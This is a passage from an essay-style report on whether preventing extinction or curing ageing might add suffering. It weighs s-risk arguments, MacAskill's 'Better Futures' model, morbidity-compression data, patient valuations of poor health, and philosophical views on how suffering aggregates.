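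DiGiovanni gives a rule for such cases. Suppose human settlement of space would be bad, and let p be the chance that someone or something else would settle space after human extinction. Preventing extinction still reduces suffering if the replacement would be more than 1/p times as bad as humans. If p were 20% after a pandemic, the replacement would have to be more than five times as bad. If p were close to 100% after an AI takeover, the AI would only have to be slightly worse than humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly all moral views would favour humans over an AI with arbitrary values, but DiGiovanni very tentatively suggests that the AI might cause slightly less suffering.

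The same point changes the break-even sum. If an AI that killed everyone would itself have a 3% chance of bringing about the bad future, survival adds only two percentage points to the danger instead of five. With G and B equal, the limit on w rises from 10 to 25. If the AI's chance were also 5%, survival would add no danger at all, and even someone with an infinite w would have no reason to prefer extinction. (If the AI might also create a good future, survival has less to offer, and the limits fall again.)

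Before starting their research, Pilz and colleagues agreed to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz, but most of them still concluded that reducing extinction risk is probably good. Bergman, the most sceptical, put the chance that it is good at 30% for a reduction with no side effects, but at 75% for the work people actually do, mainly because work on AI alignment also reduces s-risks. The others gave figures between 50% and 95%.

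### Whether survivors can correct mistakes

People who put survival first also respond to this uncertainty by appealing to option value, the value of leaving a choice to later generations. If humanity survives, those generations can learn more and decide whether to spread through space, but nobody can reverse extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this argument is sound but weak. To call off space settlement, later generations would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough unity to stop every group that wanted to go ahead. In a model where the value of the future most likely lies between −0.9 and +0.9, the option of calling off settlement adds only 0.07.

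They illustrate the weakness with made-up numbers. A person is torn between a moral view focused mostly on suffering and a balanced view that also counts happiness. On the suffering-focused view, a future run by indifferent agents is worth −100 and one run by good agents −10. On the balanced view, the figures are −5 and +100. If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who concluded that suffering matters most would call off settlement, which changes the −10 to zero and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 doesn't change, because indifferent agents would settle anyway.

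*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an online post, makes the same objection more bluntly, arguing that a future whose inhabitants had the wisdom and power to fix it would be unlikely to be a dystopia. The post also quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks most future suffering would come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, rather than from choices people make after careful thought. Gloor still gives option value some weight because later generations will know things we don't. A commenter on the post was more pessimistic, arguing that even thoughtful humans in full control might approve of cruel punishments or accept enormous suffering in exchange for greater happiness.

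Longer lives could make mistakes harder to correct. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses what would happen if one immortal dictator held all power. He might understand what is right and not care, or he might arrange never to hear an argument that could change his mind.

Option value matters in a single long life too. The cure for ageing is much less of a gamble for the woman with nerve pain if she can take it, wait to see whether doctors find a treatment, and stop if they don't.

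### Surviving or flourishing

Even if survival is good in expectation, it doesn't follow that people should work on survival first. The philosopher William MacAskill questions this priority in *Better Futures*, a series of essays he wrote partly with colleagues. In a supplement to the series, MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, treat the expected value of the future as

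S × F

Here S, for "Surviving", is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one.

MacAskill's essay *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates the model with an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making the future as good as feasible, without reducing the risk, would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

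These figures compare complete solutions, which nobody can deliver. A year's work on extinction risk might reduce it noticeably, while a year's work on the quality of the future might have no lasting effect. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He argues for work on flourishing partly because fewer people do it. He also suggests that a world which barely escapes catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average.

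MacAskill's essays are mostly about making good futures better, but s-risks also count toward F, the value of the future if we survive. If they are bad enough, F is negative, and a higher chance of survival makes the expected future worse.

Priorities can change long before that point. With the 50% and 5% chances from the break-even calculation, G equal to B, and an 80% chance of survival, halving the chance of a bad future does more good than eliminating extinction risk once w exceeds about 3.3, even though survival remains good until w reaches 10.

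*Beyond Existential Risk* continued the argument in January 2026. It criticises "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe. The rule works if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best path. The essay argues that different groups might instead divide up space and use their shares very differently, so the future could end up anywhere between worthless and the best possible.

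Its main example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of engineered diseases causing extinction from 1% to zero, but would also be permanently more authoritarian, making the whole future 5% less valuable. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could have been, compared with 95% with it. Creating the government therefore lowers expected value, even though maxipok recommends it.

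Discussion of the series continued in April, when Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited critiques from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, agreed to answer some of their questions.

### Making survival better

People on both sides can support work that would make a surviving civilisation better. Like other s-risk researchers, DiGiovanni doesn't want anyone to increase extinction risk, and he says that trying to would discredit the cause of reducing suffering. He recommends working on s-risks and on the quality of the future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want altruists to divide their efforts between reducing extinction risk and improving the future in other ways.

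Measures against war and pandemics can prevent smaller catastrophes as well as extinction, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing the smaller ones has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They add that cooperation between countries makes arms races less likely, which also reduces the risk of some of the worst outcomes that people might survive. DiGiovanni agrees that cooperation is valuable, but says that people who want more of it should promote it directly instead of hoping to get it as a side effect of work to prevent extinction.

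*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends keeping decisions open for longer. Governments could put expiry dates on treaties about space or the rights of digital minds, so that later generations would have to renew them. They could also make sure no single country or company controls the most advanced AI. MacAskill hopes to reach what he calls "viatopia", a society that can steer itself towards a near-best future without having decided in advance what that future is. Such a society would have very little existential risk and room for many moral views. Its members would also be far better placed to correct their mistakes than the survivors Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry about.

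The two sides would still disagree about measures that increase safety by restricting freedom. If the world government in the example reduced extinction risk by ten percentage points instead of one, it would pass MacAskill's test. But someone who gives suffering a high weight might reject it, because a permanent authoritarian government could make it harder to end any suffering it caused.

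## Do added years bring added suffering?

All four positions depend on guesses about what the added years would be like. Bostrom's models give every year a positive weight, and the trap calculations give some years a very negative one, but neither weight comes from data. Some data exist from a smaller life extension that has already happened. The average lifespan in the United States rose from 47 years in 1900 to 73 by 1980, and researchers still disagree about how many of the extra years were healthy.

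### Expansion, compression and equilibrium

The most pessimistic answer, that medicine was prolonging illness along with life, came from the epidemiologist Ernest Gruenberg in *The Failures of Success* (1977). Pneumonia, which doctors called "the old man's friend", used to kill many people who already had an incurable disease. From the late 1930s, sulfa drugs and then antibiotics cured the pneumonia but not the other disease, so patients lived with it for longer. Gruenberg cites two surveys of a Swedish population of about 2,500. The 1947 survey found 24 people over sixty with senile dementia, all of whom had died by 1953. The 1957 survey found 48, five of whom were still alive ten years later. The average length of the illness had at least doubled in a decade. Researchers call this pattern the expansion of morbidity, or ill health.

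Gruenberg also counts the longer lives of people with Down's syndrome among medicine's failures. Most children with the condition once died of pneumonia before age six, but by the 1970s half of those who reached five could expect to live into their fifties. Many of them would not have called their longer lives a failure. How many years people spend with an illness or disability is a separate question from whether those years are bad for them.

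The physician James Fries was more hopeful. In *Aging, Natural Death, and the Compression of Morbidity* (1980), he observes that the average lifespan had risen a great deal but the maximum had not risen at all, and he calculates that the average could reach about 85 but no higher. He argues that healthier habits could still postpone chronic illness. Since people would not die correspondingly later, their years of illness would shrink to a short period at the end of life.

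Fries's original argument therefore needs a fixed limit on lifespan, which life extension would remove. A later review, *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* (Fries, Bruce and Chakravarty, 2011), states the hypothesis in a form that does not need this limit. Morbidity shrinks if the start of chronic illness is delayed by more years than death is.

In *Changing Concepts of Morbidity and Mortality in the Elderly Population* (1982), the demographer Kenneth Manton took a position between the two. He compared American death certificates from 1968 and 1977. For most major chronic diseases, doctors who listed the disease on a certificate had become less likely to name it as the main cause of death. Manton took this as a sign that the diseases had become milder, so that people who had them lived longer and died of something else. In this "dynamic equilibrium", longer lives contain more years of illness,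 but the illness is less severe. Zimmer, Sun and Duynisveld, in *Are We Adding Pain-Free Years to Life?* (2024), note that the term also covers a simpler case, in which ill health takes up the same share of a longer life.

Suppose someone would have lived to 80 with ten years of poor health, and medicine extends that life to 120. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, using the simpler version of equilibrium. The last two columns give the value of the whole life in QALYs, with healthy years weighted at 1 and years in poor health at either +0.5 or −0.5.

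| | Years in poor health | Share of life | QALYs at +0.5 | QALYs at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 80 years | 10 | 12.5% | 75 | 65 |
| 120 years, expansion | 50 | 42% | 95 | 45 |
| 120 years, compression | 10 | 8% | 115 | 105 |
| 120 years, equilibrium | 15 | 12.5% | 112.5 | 97.5 |

The compression in this example is only relative. *Expansion or compression of long-term care in Germany between 2001 and 2009?* distinguishes relative compression, in which the unhealthy share of life falls, from absolute compression, in which the number of unhealthy years falls. Ten unhealthy years are a smaller share of a 120-year life than of an 80-year life, but the person is unhealthy for just as long.

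The longer life is worse than the original in only one case, where all the added years are unhealthy and an unhealthy year is worse than nothing. Anyone who expects life extension to do harm through illness must assume that both conditions are at least roughly true.

### Lifespan and healthspan since 1990

Researchers measure the gap between lifespan and healthspan by subtracting health-adjusted life expectancy, which gives less weight to years lived in worse health, from life expectancy. Garmany and Terzic (2024) calculated this gap from WHO data in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*. Between 2000 and 2019, global life expectancy rose by 6.5 years and health-adjusted life expectancy by 5.4, so the gap grew from 8.5 years to 9.6. It was widest in the United States, at 12.4 years, and narrowest in Lesotho, at 6.5. Women's gap was 2.4 years wider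 than men's on average, partly because women live longer.

A newer analysis by Hay, Nam and colleagues (2026), *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases*, covers a longer period. It uses the Global Burden of Disease Study, which estimates death and illness in 204 countries and territories, and finds that the morbidity gap grew from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, and that it grew everywhere except Palestine. The global increase is clear, though better diagnosis may explain part of it. The estimates for single countries are too uncertain to prove much.

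Over the same period, life expectancy rose by 9.2 years, so about a fifth of the added time was spent in ill health. That is a larger share than for life as a whole, which was 13.6% in 1990 and 14.5% in 2023. If a fifth of 40 more years were also spent in ill health, the ten bad years in the example would become about 18. That is somewhat worse than equilibrium but far below the 50 bad years under full expansion.

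Both gaps weight years of illness by severity. Someone who lives for 20 years with back pain that reduces the value of each year by a fifth adds four years to the gap, not 20. The Global Burden of Disease Study scores every condition between full health and death, so its figures can't show whether anyone's added years are worse than death.

The gap comes mostly from conditions that don't kill. In 2023, back pain and other disorders of muscles, bones and joints accounted for 1.8 years of it, mental disorders for 1.6, hearing loss and other sensory disorders for 1.1, and falls and other accidental injuries for 0.9. Hay and colleagues think this reconciles the three hypotheses. If medicine prevents a disease that mainly kills people, morbidity can shrink. If it only stops the disease from killing them, morbidity expands, and if it makes the disease milder, the result may be an equilibrium. Survivors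 also have more time to develop nonfatal conditions such as back pain.

The trend varies by country and by measure. The unhealthy share of life fell in about 15% of countries, and *The success-failure inversion in modern medicine* (2026) still calls it "genuinely contested" whether healthy life has grown in proportion to total lifespan. Zimmer and colleagues report that US studies of severe disability have tended to find compression, as has one study of cognitive impairment, while studies of chronic disease have often found expansion.

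All of these figures come from medicine that treats diseases one at a time. Slowing ageing itself might work better, but results from laboratory animals are not very encouraging. *The Strehler-Mildvan mortality correlation arises from changes in the variability of ageing* (2026) examines life-extending treatments in 30 laboratory cohorts and finds that most increased the share of life spent in ill health, in line with earlier work on the worm *C. elegans*. Of the 435 treatments it classifies, 126 reduced that share. *Life-extending interventions do not necessarily result in compression of morbidity* (2025) describes a proposed explanation. A treatment that stretches the whole course of life also stretches the period of ill health, so 10 years of ill health in an 80-year life become 15 in a 120-year life. A treatment that makes deaths cluster at a late age may compress that period.

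If a complete cure for ageing let people keep the body of a healthy 20-year-old until an accident killed them, most would have no long decline to expand or compress. Their suffering would come from whatever troubles healthy 20-year-olds now, plus any damage that built up for reasons other than ageing.

### Is a year in poor health worth living?

Most of the very old hospital patients in the study that Bostrom cites would give up no more than a month of a remaining year for excellent health. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, put this choice to 414 patients at four American medical centres, using the time trade-off, a standard way to find a quality weight. On average, the patients valued a year in their current health at 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81, although fewer than a third rated their quality of life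 as excellent or very good. Those who were still alive a year later had become slightly less willing to trade time for health.

The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reports Joel Tsevat's explanation for why older people prefer long life to better health: they adapt to illnesses they once thought they couldn't bear. He and his colleagues had earlier asked people with HIV or AIDS whether they would give up some of their remaining life for better health. Many refused to give up any time, and their answers stayed stable as the disease got worse.

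But the patients' answers varied a lot, and 6% would have accepted two weeks or less of excellent health in place of a whole year in their current health, which gives that year a weight close to zero. The question can't show whether some weights were below zero, because nobody can give up more than the whole year. The study also left out anyone too ill or confused to understand the question, presumably including the patients with the most severe dementia.

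Other surveys produce lower weights. *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010) reports a national survey of older Americans in which people valued ten years in imperfect health at just under seven in perfect health. A refusal to trade doesn't always mean that life is good, because someone who wants to stay alive no matter what will report a high weight even in misery. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* (2024) collects studies in which people who valued staying alive for its own sake gave up fewer years.

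Patients also say that some conditions would be worse than death. In 2015 and 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients at a Philadelphia hospital to compare various conditions with dying. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 69% said that bladder and bowel incontinence would be as bad as death or worse, 67% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 54% said so of needing care around the clock. More than 70% thought that life in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death. *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) summarises earlier research in which a large minority of people, and sometimes a majority, rated severe dementia worse than death.

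Rubin doesn't take these answers literally. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, published by CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, she points out that most of the patients didn't have the conditions they were rating. People who imagine being incontinent think about the incontinence and forget the rest of life, and they underestimate how well they would adapt. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* (2012) similarly warns that a person who calls dementia or permanent unconsciousness worse than death may not mean that doctors should let everyone in that state die.

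Adaptation is a good reason to doubt the figure for incontinence. It's a weaker reason to doubt what people say about severe dementia, because someone who can no longer make plans or recognise their family may not be able to adapt in the same way.

How long poor health lasts also matters. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026) reports Australian interviews about such choices, in which almost half of the participants described a very poor state of health that they would accept for a while but not for long. More time became unwelcome after anywhere from three months to two years. These people were imagining illness, and might have coped for longer than they expected. But if they were right, a health state could have a positive weight over one year and a negative weight over a hundred, and adding up yearly weights would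 make a long illness look better than it is.

The setting also changes people's answers. *Does context matter?* (2025) asked people in three countries to value a standard set of health states. British participants rated 12% of the states worse than death when the question gave no background, and 25% when it described a dying patient with three months to live and little support. The share at least doubled in Australia and Ireland too. So the number of lives worse than death in a long-lived society would depend partly on how well it looked after people, as well as on how ill they were.

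Together, these findings make it unlikely that the bottom right of the earlier table describes the average person. Most people with ordinary illnesses would be glad to have the extra years. The danger is for a minority whose condition is severe and doesn't improve, and they may not show up in an average at all.

### What a cure for ageing would leave behind

Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure ageing and all diseases together. It might, but the two cures could arrive at different times, for a reason Gruenberg noticed in 1977. Medical researchers had concentrated on the diseases that kill, and he had wrongly predicted that they would turn to the disabling ones once the main fatal diseases were under control. Deaths are easy to count, and Rubin makes the same point about hospitals, which find it easier to measure mortality than states worse than death.

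AI could inherit this bias. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. A machine can measure lung capacity, but researchers have to ask patients whether a drug relieves pain or despair, and patients often feel better on a placebo too.

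A cure for ageing would by itself make bereavement much rarer, and probably dementia too if it worked on the brain. But pain and depression could last decades longer, and cruelty could last indefinitely.

#### Pain

Zimmer and colleagues tracked Americans over seventy from 1993 to 2018 by asking whether pain often troubled them and whether it made everyday activities difficult. A 70-year-old man in 1993 could expect 14.1 more years of life, 1.4 of them with pain that limited his activities. By 2016, he could expect 15.9 more years, 3.5 of them with limiting pain. For women, the years with limiting pain rose from 3.1 to 5.2. Men and women both gained just under two years of life but had fewer pain-free years at the end of the period than at the start, although the pain-free figures varied too much between surveys to establish a steady decline. People aged 90 had no such increase in pain.

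This is about as close as real data come to Gruenberg's prediction. The same study also has an encouraging result for the woman with nerve pain. About a fifth of the people who reported limiting pain in one survey reported no pain in the next, usually two years later. Chronic pain is often not permanent, and a longer life gives people more chances to recover or to see a new treatment arrive.

New treatments arrive slowly. In January 2025, American regulators approved suzetrigine, a painkiller that blocks pain signals in the nerves without acting on the brain as opioids do, but only for acute pain, such as pain after surgery. In an earlier trial by its maker, Vertex, patients with chronic pain from sciatica improved by about two points on a ten-point scale, but so did patients on the placebo. Better AI may well find a drug that works for chronic pain too.

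#### Depression

Depression, like nerve pain, can begin at any age, and rejuvenation would leave its causes largely in place. As a rough guide, mental disorders now take 1.6 years from a life of 73.8, or about 2% of it. At the same rate, a life of 1,400 years would lose about 30 years to them. Almost anyone would accept that in exchange for the other 1,370. But some people would lose far more than others, and a person whose depression never lifted could spend most of those centuries depressed.

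AI can already do some of the work of a therapist. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, publishing the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Participants with depression who used it for four weeks saw their symptoms fall by about half on average, considerably more than those on a waiting list. That comparison favors the chatbot, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and four weeks is too short to show much about an illness that often returns. Still, software that costs almost nothing to copy could reach a great many people who now get no treatment. Its potential to help people who have already tried everything else is much less clear.

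#### Dementia

Because dementia is so closely tied to age, a treatment that rejuvenated the brain would presumably delay or prevent it. Existing treatments do much less. Lecanemab, the first drug to clearly slow Alzheimer's disease in a large trial, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. In November 2025, Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide, its diabetes and weight-loss drug, had failed to slow the disease in two trials with almost 4,000 people. AI might quickly suggest better candidates, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients declined more slowly.

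*The impact of modifiable risk factor reduction on future dementia burden* (2025) argues that cutting risk factors will probably postpone dementia rather than prevent it. The delay is a real benefit to someone who then dies of something else at 90, but it is worth much less to someone who will live to 900.

The worst case is a treatment that rejuvenates the rest of the body before anyone can protect the brain. Hearts and livers may be easier to repair or replace because they don't store memories. Regrown brain cells might restore the ability to think, but not memories that had existed only in the cells they replaced. A patient with severe dementia and the heart of a 20-year-old could live for centuries in a condition that many people consider worse than death. The Swedish patients whose illness lasted twice as long in 1957 as in 1947 would be a mild precedent. Dementia is less likely than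 pain or depression to outlast ageing, but the result could be far worse if it did.

#### Bereavement

Suppose someone always has ten people they love, and makes a new friend whenever one dies. If each of the ten has a one-in-40 chance of dying every year, this person loses about ten loved ones in 40 years. If the yearly chance falls to one in 1,400, they lose about ten in 1,400 years. The longer life contains roughly the same number of bereavements, but they come about once every 140 years instead of once every four.

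Grief is therefore an exception to the pattern so far, since the yearly amount falls as fast as the lifespan grows. The remaining deaths would mostly be sudden, from accidents, and people might find them harder to accept when nobody had to die of old age. Some grief also doesn't fade. American psychiatrists added prolonged grief disorder to their diagnostic manual in 2022, and a parent who never recovered from the loss of a child could mourn for a thousand years. The hardest losses might come at the start, when people who had received a cure remembered those who died a few months before it arrived.

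#### Cruelty

Medicine for ageing would not make people kinder. Old age would no longer weaken violent partners, bullying employers and abusive parents, who would stay strong for as long as their victims did. Victims who escaped would at least have much longer to recover, and better treatment for trauma could help them. AI could help people leave an abusive home, but it could just as easily help an abuser monitor them. Progress in biology can't settle which use prevails, because that depends on law and power. Rulers raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

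### Pearce's proposal to abolish suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to remove the capacity for suffering, rather than treat suffering as a list of separate problems, as the discussion above does. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argues that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. People differ in their usual level of happiness, and much of the difference is genetic. Parents could choose or edit genes to give their children a higher level, and over many generations the lower end of the scale would disappear. Pearce still wants happiness to vary from person to person and over time, but between good and wonderful instead of between terrible and good.

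If this worked, an added year of life might be less happy than the one before, but it couldn't be worse than not living that year. Longer lives would then carry no risk of the kind this report examines.

The obvious objection is that pain protects us. In 2006, geneticists studying families in northern Pakistan described children who had never felt pain because of a single faulty gene. One boy, who had earned money in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals, died before he was 14 after jumping from a roof. Pearce replies that an organism needs a warning, but the warning doesn't have to hurt, because a drop from great pleasure to mild pleasure could carry the same information. His favourite example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who reached her sixties before doctors found that rare mutations had left her almost free of pain and anxiety. She had burned herself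 without noticing, but she had also lived a full and cheerful life. Her case shows that such a life is possible, though one case can't show that everybody would do as well.

Timing is a more serious difficulty for anyone alive today. Choosing the genes of embryos does nothing for the adults who will take the first treatments for ageing, and they would need gene therapy in the brain. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a deadly metabolic disorder using a gene-editing therapy made for him alone in about six months. It corrected one letter of one gene in the liver, an easy organ to reach, whereas thousands of genetic differences seem to affect mood, most of them very slightly. Superintelligence might solve these problems quickly. Without it, a cure for ageing could easily arrive before gene therapy for mood, and Pearce himself has usually described ending suffering as a project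 for centuries.

Pearce's plan could also hide the harm it was meant to prevent. The selfish ruler in the discussion of Bostrom's paper brainwashed his subjects into gratitude, and a government could use genes that make people happier in the same way. Pearce thinks the opposite is more likely, since low mood tends to make people submissive and high mood makes them active. He may be right about most people, but someone who merely can't be made unhappy has lost one of the usual reasons to resist.

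### Whether very long lives go bad by themselves

In the cases discussed so far, added years were bad only when something specific went wrong in them. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that an endless life would go bad even in perfect health. This goes further than the "full cup" view, on which extra years merely stop adding much. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman, Elina Makropulos, whom an elixir has kept at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she finally refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

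Williams bases his argument on what he calls categorical desires, the desires that give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up can be one. Wanting a comfortable bed isn't, since it only matters to people who are going to be alive anyway. Williams thinks that anyone who lives long enough will face a dilemma. If their character stays the same, everything that could matter to a person like that will eventually have happened to them, and they will run out of categorical desires. If their character keeps changing so that new things matter, it is doubtful whether they now have any reason to want the future person's life.

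The American philosopher John Martin Fischer answered this in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He agrees that some pleasures exhaust themselves. A person who climbs a mountain just to prove they can has no reason to climb it again. But other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable, and people don't tire of them if they come at reasonable intervals and in enough variety. Fischer also thinks Williams sets an unfair standard, because ordinary lives contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living. People already go through large changes of character between the ages of 15 and 60, and they don't usually regard this as a kind of death if the changes come gradually and for reasons they can understand.

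Fischer's argument is stronger, at least for lives of the length that Bostrom has in mind. Williams's argument is about lives with no end, and 1,400 years may not be long enough to use up everything that could interest a person, particularly in a world that keeps changing and where memories fade. Elina Makropulos is also an unfair test, because she has to hide her age and watch everyone she loves grow old and die. She might have been much less cold if her friends had taken the elixir too. The little evidence that exists concerns people in their eighties, and Tsevat's patients were not tired of life. Nobody knows what it would be like to be 800, and some people would surely get bored much sooner than others.

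In any case, boredom is a danger only to people who can't stop living. Williams ends by saying that we are lucky to have the chance to die, and Elina Makropulos takes hers. In the earlier example, 40 happy years are outweighed by the 1,360 slightly bad ones that follow. If that person could see that things were not going to improve and chose to stop after the fortieth year, the total would be +32 instead of −104. Someone who was free to stop could take a cure for ageing, live for a few centuries and lose very little if Williams turned out to be right.

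That freedom is worth much less to people with some of the other conditions described here. Someone with severe dementia can no longer decide to stop. People with severe depression can, but the illness may convince them that their lives are hopeless when they would have improved. If they then stopped, they would lose far more years than someone who dies by suicide today.

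## How suffering adds up over time and across people

Nearly every total so far is the badness of a year multiplied by the number of years. This rule seems obvious when comparing one year of pain with two, but it is harder to accept when a very long stretch of mild discomfort comes out worse than torture, which can easily happen in a life of 1,400 years.

### Intensity times duration

The psychologists Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) explain the rule with a course of painful daily injections. A patient who has nine injections instead of seven suffers the pain of two more. If every injection hurts equally, the total pain is the pain of one injection times the number of injections. They think the claim that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse has "the force of a logical principle."

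Pain may not feel the same in its thousandth year as in its first. If people get used to it, its yearly weight, which is negative, moves towards zero. If it wears them down, the weight becomes more negative. The total is the sum of the yearly weights in either case.

Adding up suffering over time can give implausible results when the suffering is mild but lasts very long. Suppose an itch reduces the value of every year by 1%. The loss is 0.4 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) over 40 years and 14 over 1,400 years. A year of torture, weighted at −10, means a loss of 11 QALYs, including the good year it replaces. By this arithmetic, someone with 1,400 years ahead should agree to a year of torture to get rid of the itch, which hardly anyone would do.

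Small harms also add up across people. If all eight billion of us get a headache that lowers the value of one hour by a tenth, we lose about 91,000 QALYs in total. Torturing one person for 1,400 years at −10 loses 15,400 QALYs, so if we simply add up QALYs, the headaches are about six times as bad.

One reply is that people can't picture such large numbers. Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, cite research showing that our feelings hardly grow with the number of victims, even from one victim to eight. Perhaps eight billion headaches really are that bad and we just can't feel it. This reply is less convincing for the itch, because someone who has had it for 40 years knows quite well what another 40 would be like, and would probably still refuse the torture.

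The same problem arises with happiness. In 1986 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a century of ecstasy with an endless life barely worth living, in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. The endless life eventually contains more happiness, but Parfit thought the century would be better.

### Lexical thresholds

Some philosophers avoid these results by drawing a line between mild and extreme suffering. On their view, any amount of extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering, so no number of itchy years can be as bad as torture. They call the line a lexical threshold, after the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B.

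The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a choice between dying painlessly now and going through a week of the worst possible torture followed by 40 years of bliss in a perfect virtual world. People who refuse the torture apparently think that 40 years of bliss can't make up for it. If they would accept it for 1,400 years of bliss, they think that it takes a very large amount of bliss to outweigh the torture, but not that the torture is too bad for any amount to outweigh.

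This tests only whether happiness can outweigh torture. Someone could deny that it can and still think that enough itches can be worse than torture. But people who reject the first claim often reject the second, and the Center on Long-Term Risk also notes that many people believe minor pains never add up to torture.

Knutsson and Vinding, who defend suffering-focused views, suggest a reason for treating extreme suffering as special. Unlike people with an itch, its victims often find it unbearable and judge that nothing could make up for it, and Knutsson and Vinding think others should respect that judgement. A threshold also helps with an objection by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, which they discuss. If only suffering matters, it would be better to create nothing than a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom briefly has toothache, and Hurka calls this absurd. Someone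 who gives priority only to suffering above a threshold can agree, because a brief toothache falls well below it.

The main objection to thresholds is that a chain of small steps connects the two kinds of suffering. The American philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed arguments of this type in the 1990s. A pain that is 10% milder than torture but lasts 20% longer seems worse overall than one day of torture. The same change can then be repeated, making the pain 10% milder and 20% longer each time. After 66 steps, the pain is less than a thousandth as intense as the torture, about as mild as the itch, and lasts for 460 years. If every step makes things worse, the itch is worse than the torture. Someone who lived for 1,400 years could experience the whole of that final pain, which is far longer than anyone alive today could live.

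Anyone who believes in a threshold has to reject one step in the chain and hold that some pain is so much worse than one 10% milder that no length of the milder pain could match it. Knutsson and Vinding's victims suggest that this step might come where pain stops being bearable. But that point varies from person to person and from day to day, and a pain that is only just bearable is still terrible. A defender also has to say how long agony must last to count, since a tenth of a second is surely not worse than a lifetime of migraines. Temkin himself questioned whether "worse than" always carries over from one end of a chain to the other. If it doesn't, we can't rank every life on a single scale, and the sums used in this debate lose their meaning.

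A very steep scale without a break is easier to defend. If a year of torture has a weight of −1,000, it takes about 100,000 years of itching to match that year, so even a 1,400-year life of constant itching wouldn't be as bad. Large populations are still a problem, though a smaller one. Everyone on Earth would need to have the headache for about 15 hours, instead of 10 minutes, to match one person's 1,400 years of torture.

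On both a steep scale and a threshold view, the minor troubles of a long life matter very little compared with even a small chance of being trapped in agony. But a strict threshold, applied to risks, makes *any* chance of agony more important than all the ordinary pain that better medicine could relieve, while a steep scale lets people treat some chances as too small to worry about.

### Pain as people remember it

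These arguments rely on people's judgements about pain, which depend surprisingly little on how long the pain lasts. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment with 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand for a minute in water at 14°C, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he held the other hand in water at the same temperature for a minute, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. For most students, the last 30 seconds still hurt, but noticeably less.

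The experimenters then asked which trial the students wanted to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. If they had wanted as little pain as possible, none of them would have chosen it. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly eased towards the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. Most of those who chose the long trial weren't confused about how long the trials lasted. On average, the students correctly judged it to be longer, but their judgments of length had little connection with their choices.

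Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by what psychologists now call the peak-end rule. People judge an unpleasant episode mainly by its worst moment and its last moment, and largely neglect its length. The long trial had the same worst moment as the short one and a better last moment. The researchers consider the choice a mistake, and doubt that any of these students would have preferred to keep his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after the first minute.

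Something similar happens with colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a flexible tube. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) summarises a 1996 study in which patients' memories of the pain closely followed how intense it was at its worst and during the last three minutes. Some colonoscopies took 4 minutes and others more than an hour, but patients didn't remember the long ones as especially unpleasant.

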